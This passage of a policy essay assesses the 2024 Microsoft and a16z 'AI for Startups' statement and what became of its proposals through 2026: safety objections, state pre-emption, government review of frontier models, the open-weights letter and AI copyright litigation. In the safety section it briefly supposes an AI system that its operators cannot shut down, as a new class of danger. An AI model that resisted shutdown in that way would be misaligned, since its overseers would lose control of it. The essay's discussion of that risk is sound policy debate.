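The few direct comments on the joint statement were mostly mild. M.G. Siegler, who writes the technology newsletter Spyglass, thought it sounded like Andreessen "watered down by a bunch of lawyers". He called it "largely vanilla" in *Dispatch 001*, but was interested in its support for open-source AI because OpenAI, Microsoft and many of a16z's companies kept their models closed. Neowin's *Microsoft and A16z offer policy ideas for AI startups* also described Microsoft's position as surprising because the company was close to OpenAI.

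Siegler also pointed out that the Open Source Initiative, which Microsoft and Meta both support, had just published a definition of open-source AI that would exclude Llama. His description of Microsoft was a little too broad, since it had released some small models openly, including Phi-3 that April. A company can also keep its own models closed and ask the government to let others publish theirs without contradicting itself. The complaint is fairer as a question about how committed the two firms would have been to a law protecting open models if it had run into trouble, since neither would have depended on it.

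He disliked the phrase "Little Tech" too, for a different reason from Karpf's. He found it belittling.

Chris McKay, who founded the AI news site Maginative, was more enthusiastic in *Microsoft and a16z Propose Joint Public Policy Ideas for AI Startups* (2024). He agreed with most of the proposals and thought the alliance was powerful because it joined two sides of the industry. He particularly liked the open data commons because he thought carefully checked public data could make AI systems more reliable and fair. But he called the right to learn "a contentious issue and likely the hardest one to get right". He wondered whether AI learns or is merely trained, whether the difference matters in law, and whether Congress should write new rules or adapt the old ones.

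Advocates for artists have attacked the idea behind the right to learn, though apparently not this statement of it. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who campaigns for AI companies to license their training data, wrote that "you don't need to train on novels and pop songs" to get AI's benefits in science. The Trichordist's *There Is No 'Right to Train'*, which quotes him, calls the supposed right a "safe harbor for piracy". Newton-Rex's point works well against anyone who defends copying novels by citing cures for cancer, but less well against Nadella and colleagues, who were thinking of startups in general, including ones that sell writing tools.

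The law journal essay *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* is more constructive. Because machines learn so much faster and more cheaply than people, it proposes a separate "learnright" that would let copyright holders license their work for AI training. In *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, Perault (2026) argues against ideas of this kind. He says that people should be free to analyse anything they can lawfully access, and that new restrictions would hurt startups and concentrate the market. He has a point about concentration, because a large company can afford licences that a startup can't. But a legislature could deal with that by setting low fees for small developers, and a startup's lack of money is a weak reason not to pay a novelist who wants to be paid.

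### Safety objections and replies

Safety advocates appear to have published very little about the joint statement itself. Transformer listed it on 8 November under lobbying news, quoting three phrases without comment. It did criticise other items in the same issue, writing "Citation needed!" after an Economist editorial defending open models and after Horowitz's claim that AI progress had slowed. The objections below are to the statement's ideas, which many other people also held.

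One objection is that rules aimed at misuse don't cover accidents or loss of control. According to Transformer, in an October 2024 memorandum the White House had already told the government's AI Safety Institute to test models for risks from "system autonomy" as well as from cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

Martin Casado, an a16z partner, published the firm's best reply six weeks after the joint statement, in a Fortune commentary titled *a16z partner Martin Casado*. Casado (2024) argued that regulators should concentrate on "marginal risk", meaning a new class of danger that existing policy cannot handle, such as computer worms in the early days of the internet. He wrote that existing rules already apply to every AI system, and that governments should depart from them only once researchers understand what risks AI adds. So far, in his view, researchers had mostly hypotheticals.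 He recalled that many people had thought GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, too dangerous to release, and that much stronger models had since done little harm. He also said that deepfakes had no meaningful effect on the 2024 election.

The principle is sound, but it doesn't favour misuse rules in particular. A system that its operators cannot shut down would clearly be a new class of danger, so by Casado's own definition it would justify new law. The disagreement is over how likely such a system is. GPT-2 and deepfakes don't help much with that question, because both are cases of feared misuse. Casado's other example, that some cars now drive more safely than people, does concern accidents. But it fits poorly with his opposition to rules on developers, because California requires companies to get a permit before testing driverless cars on public roads.

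Critics also object that punishment after the fact works badly for catastrophes. Suppose a company worth $50 million releases a system that causes $10 billion of damage. Even if a court took everything the company owned, the victims would recover only 0.5% of their losses. The company therefore has little financial reason to guard against anything worse than a $50 million accident. In the week of the joint statement, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned that "the window for proactive risk prevention is closing fast" and asked governments to require companies to publish safety policies and risk evaluations, with some way to verify them.

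Casado answered that acting early can backfire. He cited attempts to "regulate math" and to put backdoors in encryption as policies that had failed and might even have weakened security. Buchanan, from the administration that Andreessen accused of planning to control AI, partly agreed, telling Klein that officials need some understanding of what they are doing before they act on policy. But he concluded that the government should build institutions that could acquire that understanding.

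The weak point in Casado's case is that somebody has to collect the evidence he wants, and developers hold much of it. Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who appeared beside him at a conference that December, also wanted policy to follow evidence. *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore* (Brice, 2024) reports that she favoured transparency and monitoring as well. A duty to disclose test results would be a rule for developers, but it would place little burden on them and would help settle the argument about marginal risk. Casado's evidence also came from the models of 2024, so his conclusion needs rechecking whenever models become more capable.

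The last objection is that nobody can recall model weights once they are public. On the day of the joint statement, the newsletter Transformer covered a Reuters report that Chinese researchers, two of them from a military institute, had built an intelligence tool on Meta's Llama 2. Meta replied that its terms forbade such use, but Transformer observed that Meta couldn't enforce them on people who already had the weights. American misuse laws have the same problem, since US prosecutors have no power over laboratories in China.

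One decent reply is that the tool didn't seem to be any good, and that Llama 2 may have added little to what the researchers could have built without it, which is the comparison Casado asks for. Another came from Dean Ball and Keegan McBride, two policy writers whom Transformer quoted a week later. They warned that if American companies stopped publishing models, the world might rely on Chinese ones. Andreessen had made a security argument that March, when he told the economist Tyler Cowen, "It is really hard to do security without open source" (Cowen, 2024, *Marc Andreessen and I talk AI at an a16z American Dynamism event*).

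These replies are more convincing for some models than for others. If equally capable weights are already available, one more release changes little, and a restriction would mostly burden honest users. But the developer of the first open model with a dangerous new ability has to decide whether to release it before anyone has seen what the public will do with it. Waiting for evidence of harm means publishing first, and the developer can't undo the release if it proves harmful. A government can at least repeal a rule that proves too strict, although the startups that the rule put out of business may not come back.

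## What became of the proposals, 2025 to December 2026

### Regulation and the states

"AI for Startups" called for a benefit-cost test without saying whether it should bind Congress, the states or both. The states soon worried a16z more than Congress did. In *The Evidence Gap*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) counted more than 1,000 AI bills introduced in state legislatures in 2025, and over 1,500 in roughly the first three months of 2026.

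Republicans in Congress first tried to suspend state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The vote was a heavy defeat for pre-emption, but it is little evidence of how much support use-based rules had. The moratorium would have suspended state laws without replacing them with federal ones, so a senator who fully agreed with the joint statement could still have voted against it.

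The White House then tried to restrain the states without new legislation. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules. A later executive order told the Commerce Department to identify such laws and created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, wrote that a16z had "successfully pushed" for an order against state AI laws and had helped launch a $100 million super PAC, a committee that can spend without limit on elections. Johnston is a hostile critic whose article surveys what he considers the firm's most notorious investments, but even he credits a16z's own lobbying and not its alliance with Microsoft.

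By April 2026 a16z's policy staff had turned their attention to the courts. American judges can strike down a state law that interferes too much with trade between states, even if Congress has passed nothing on the subject. Under the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), they ask whether the law's burden on that trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Ramaswamy and Perault argue that judges almost never have the data to answer this. They point out that in *Pike* itself the Supreme Court called the state's interest "minimal" without explaining how to measure it. The question had just become urgent for xAI, one of a16z's investments, which had sued over Colorado's AI Act the week before, partly on these grounds.

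Their solution, which is more specific than anything in the joint statement, is to collect the data. Every state AI bill would come with an estimate of compliance costs, evidence of how common the harm is and how far the law would reduce it, and a list of less restrictive alternatives that the drafters had rejected. A government office would check every six to twelve months whether the estimates had been accurate. Companies could report their costs anonymously, and the White House office that reviews federal regulations would publish its own analyses of state laws.

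However, the courts' test is much easier for a law to pass than the one in a16z and Microsoft's joint statement. Ramaswamy and Perault acknowledge that a law costing $2 for every $1 of benefit might survive in court, because the excess might not be clear enough. That law would fail the joint statement's test, as would a law whose benefits nobody could measure. Better data can't make the courts' test stricter, so legislators would have to adopt the joint statement's test themselves.

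The data would also be much better for common harms than for rare ones. A year of police reports could show whether a law against voice-cloning fraud was working. But if a rule is meant to prevent a disaster with a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, the first annual review will almost certainly find no disaster, whether or not the rule does anything. The compliance costs, however, will appear in companies' accounts. A judge who relied on that review would see costs and no benefits. Ramaswamy and Perault mention the old objection that some benefits are "priceless" and say they aren't trying to settle it.

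### Microsoft and the review of frontier models

Meanwhile, Smith was dealing with a federal government that had begun to intervene in model releases. Because it saw a cybersecurity risk in Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the Commerce Department used export-control law in June 2026 to make the company withdraw them everywhere. A few weeks later, officials pressed OpenAI to delay the general launch of GPT-5.6 and limit early access to partners the government had vetted. Nolan (2026) reported in *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy* that both restrictions had eased by the second week of July.

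President Trump had also issued an executive order in June that set up a voluntary review of models before release and explicitly avoided licensing. The government's treatment of Anthropic cast doubt on whether the review was voluntary. According to Smith, officials asked the company to take Fable off the market, and when it refused, they used export controls because they had no other tool. The government published no standard for either decision and didn't disclose who counted as a trusted partner or which models it wanted to vet next.

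Smith thought the government had been right to act on an urgent security concern, and he told Nolan that frontier models need assessment before release. But he objected to the method. He said the country had "regulation without transparent or complete rules", which left businesses unable to plan. He wanted a government with "enough of a touch" to do what was necessary without being heavy-handed. He also gave a commercial reason, which was that foreign customers won't buy American AI services if they fear that Washington may cut them off.

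An assessment before release is a duty on developers, so Smith was asking for something the joint statement had left out. In that interview, at least, he did not repeat his 2023 proposal for licences. It is unclear whether Microsoft still wants them. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared five developers that November and still took Microsoft's position mainly from the 2023 licensing paper. This suggests that the company had neither replaced nor withdrawn that paper.

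a16z's view of pre-release review is harder to establish. The best evidence is Ramaswamy's letter opposing the safety duties in SB 1047. But that was in 2024, about a state bill, and the April 2026 essay is about state laws as well. A firm that fought mandatory testing in California might accept a voluntary review in Washington, particularly if the alternative was an export-control order.

The episode was awkward for a16z's founders in any case. Andreessen had accused Biden officials of planning to control AI, and now the administration he and Horowitz had supported was taking models off the market. Techdirt concluded in June that their politics had always been about access and power, but that charge about their motives doesn't help much in working out what the firm thinks about testing.

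Microsoft and a16z probably disagree on this one subject, much as they did in 2023, but they have not fallen out. Fifteen days after Smith's interview appeared, Microsoft published a letter on open models that a16z also signed.

### Open models

In July 2025 the administration seemed receptive to the joint statement's request to protect open models, because its AI Action Plan encouraged developers to release open-source and open-weight models. A year later it was considering whether to ban or limit open-weight models, amid alarm about Chinese ones. Masnick (2026), in *frontier models*, reported that the chipmaker Nvidia organised the industry's reply.

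Microsoft published that letter on its own site as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. Miller (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* that more than 20 companies initially backed it. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including a16z, Amazon, Meta, Mistral and Y Combinator.

The signatories repeat the 2024 argument about access but are more precise about what they are defending. Instead of "open source", they refer to open-weight models, defined as those "that anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". This avoids the dispute over whether a developer must also publish its training data, but it doesn't quite settle how to treat licences like Llama 4's, which excludes the very largest companies.

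They also concede the main safety objection, that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The 2024 signatories had not mentioned this objection. They respond that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability to find and fix weaknesses. They add that closed models can also fail or be stolen, and that relying on a few creates single points of failure.

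The argument about defenders is fairly good for cybersecurity, where a company that finds a hole in its software can patch it. It is weaker for biological weapons, because a hospital with a copy of the same model can't use it to make patients immune, and a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a software update.

The removal of Fable 5 supports both sides of the debate over open weights. A British lawmaker complained that hospitals and researchers had lost access to crucial technology overnight, which couldn't have happened if they had been running downloaded weights on their own machines. But the government could get Fable withdrawn only because Anthropic controlled access to it. If Anthropic had published the weights and officials had then discovered the same cybersecurity risk, no order could have recalled the copies, including any held by criminals.

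For that reason, Smith's call for assessment before release seems more important for open models than for closed ones. The letter's signatories make no such call. They ask officials to avoid "premature restrictions" and prefer protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but do not say how anyone should demonstrate a harm before the weights are released.

A passage on distillation has no counterpart in the 2024 text. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The second model, often smaller and cheaper to run, picks up some of the first one's abilities. The signatories call this a widely used technique and part of a long tradition of building on existing technology. They accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern and favor targeted measures against them, but they don't say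 what makes an effort unlawful. This is difficult to define because a developer that sells access to its model may forbid customers to train competing models on the answers, and a startup that ignores the contract uses the same technique as one that has permission.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not sign the letter at first. OpenAI and Google signed within days, after news coverage had focused on their absence, but Anthropic still did not. It had never released an open-weight model. Masnick, a firm supporter of open weights, reported that Anthropic said it opposed a ban, but he accused it of wanting to outlaw everything that makes such models good. That is an opponent's summary, and Anthropic's broader policy suggests a more charitable reason for not signing. Pielemeier and colleagues found that it wants a new agency that could test frontier models and block a release that poses a significant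 risk of catastrophic harm. Open releases would be the agency's hardest decisions, because it would get only one chance to block each one. Anthropic also sells closed models and would lose business to free ones, just as Microsoft and Nvidia would gain business from people who need computers to run them.

### The right to learn

In February 2026 a16z published a narrower version of the 2024 claim about copyright. Perault renamed it the "freedom to learn" and wrote that it "is not infinite". He argued that a developer may not get around a paywall just to learn from what is behind it, and that a newspaper should be able to sue if somebody uses a model to produce an article substantially similar to its own. He also relied on fair use by name, which the 2024 signatories had not done. His position applies use-based regulation to copyright, since the law would allow the training and punish the infringing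 output.

a16z's *AI's Data Access Question*, a podcast episode, contains a better answer to the objection that machines don't learn as people do. Derek Slater, a copyright specialist who has consulted for a16z, tells Perault that the right belongs to the person: "I'm the one using the machine." On this view nobody has to show that a model resembles a human reader, any more than a statistician has to show it of a spreadsheet. But it still leaves the copying to be justified.

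Publishers would find one of Perault's other proposals harder to accept. He doesn't want them to use contracts to forbid what fair use permits, and he wants technical signals against AI training to remain voluntary. A newspaper that let people read its site for free but didn't want developers to train on it could then only ask them not to. Its only firm protection would be a paywall. Perault worries that publishers will restrict access to more of the web, and his proposal would give them another reason to do so.

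American courts had by then drawn a rather similar line by a different route. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, on 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use, but that Anthropic's building of a general-purpose library from pirated books was not. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, lists the case as settled. The settlement was $1.5 billion, which PYMNTS, citing Reuters, described as the largest known copyright payout in American history. A developer can therefore have a good fair use argument for training and still owe a large sum for how it acquired the books.

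Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but he thought that training on copyrighted books without permission would usually not be fair use, because a model can flood the market with competing work even if it never repeats a sentence from them. Meta won because the authors suing it had produced too little evidence of this harm. "AI for Startups" and Chhabria both started from copyright's purpose of encouraging new work, but Chhabria worried that AI training would discourage writers.

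Neither judge recognised a separate right to learn. In early 2026, Morrison Foerster's *AI trends for 2026 copyright litigation* described a developing consensus that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, along with sharp disagreements on other issues.

The first appeals court ruling went against the developer, Ross Intelligence. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, in Philadelphia, rejected its fair use defence, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Ross had trained a legal search engine on headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that Thomson Reuters writes for its Westlaw service. The trial judge had found that copying a company's material to build a rival to its product was not transformative.

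Ross was a small company challenging an incumbent, the kind of business the joint statement was supposed to help. It closed in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, five years before it lost the appeal. But its search engine only found existing opinions, and the judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The decision also doesn't bind courts in New York or California, where the largest cases are. In one of those, the music publishers' suit against Anthropic over song lyrics, the judge called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" at an October hearing, as Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported.

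The most important case for Microsoft is the one The New York Times brought against it and OpenAI in December 2023. On 4 September 2026, both companies and five news organisations asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide central questions without a trial. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* contrasted OpenAI's finding of 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, or about one in 830,000, with the publishers' claim that the companies had taken 10.8 million articles. Both figures could be right, since OpenAI was counting reproductions in the model's output and the publishers were counting articles used as input. Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use* reported that Microsoft's motion defended training the model behind Copilot on books and news.

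The Justice Department had already sided with the companies in a filing on 1 September. It wrote that the creative possibilities and public benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm", as quoted in Associated Press' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (2026). The Times replied that the administration was siding with "a handful of trillion-dollar AI companies" against the people whose work those companies had stolen. Stein may give the government's view some weight, but he is free to disagree.

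The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, filed a brief supporting neither side. It thinks training the models was probably fair use but that ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers probably isn't, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. The dispute over that practice may outlast this case. Perault's essay would allow a chatbot to summarise a page for a user who could lawfully read it, so much will depend on how judges distinguish a summary from a reproduction. On 2 November the parties were still waiting for Stein's ruling. The last briefs were due on 6 November, and Stein had set no hearing date when he approved that timetable in March, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026).

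### Public data, procurement and skills

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 also covered the joint statement's less disputed requests. It recommended better scientific data sets, wider access to federal data, common procurement tools to let agencies choose among AI models, and AI literacy programmes and retraining for workers. These were recommendations to agencies, and a choice of models does not in itself mean more contracts for startups. In February 2026 a16z's Perault complained that useful data from NASA and the National Institutes of Health often sat behind paywalls or in awkward formats. He asked again for an "Open Data Commons", this time to be run by a proposed National AI Competitiveness Institute. In July 2026 the signatories of the open-weights letter were still asking for public investment in shared data sets and in computing power for startups and researchers.
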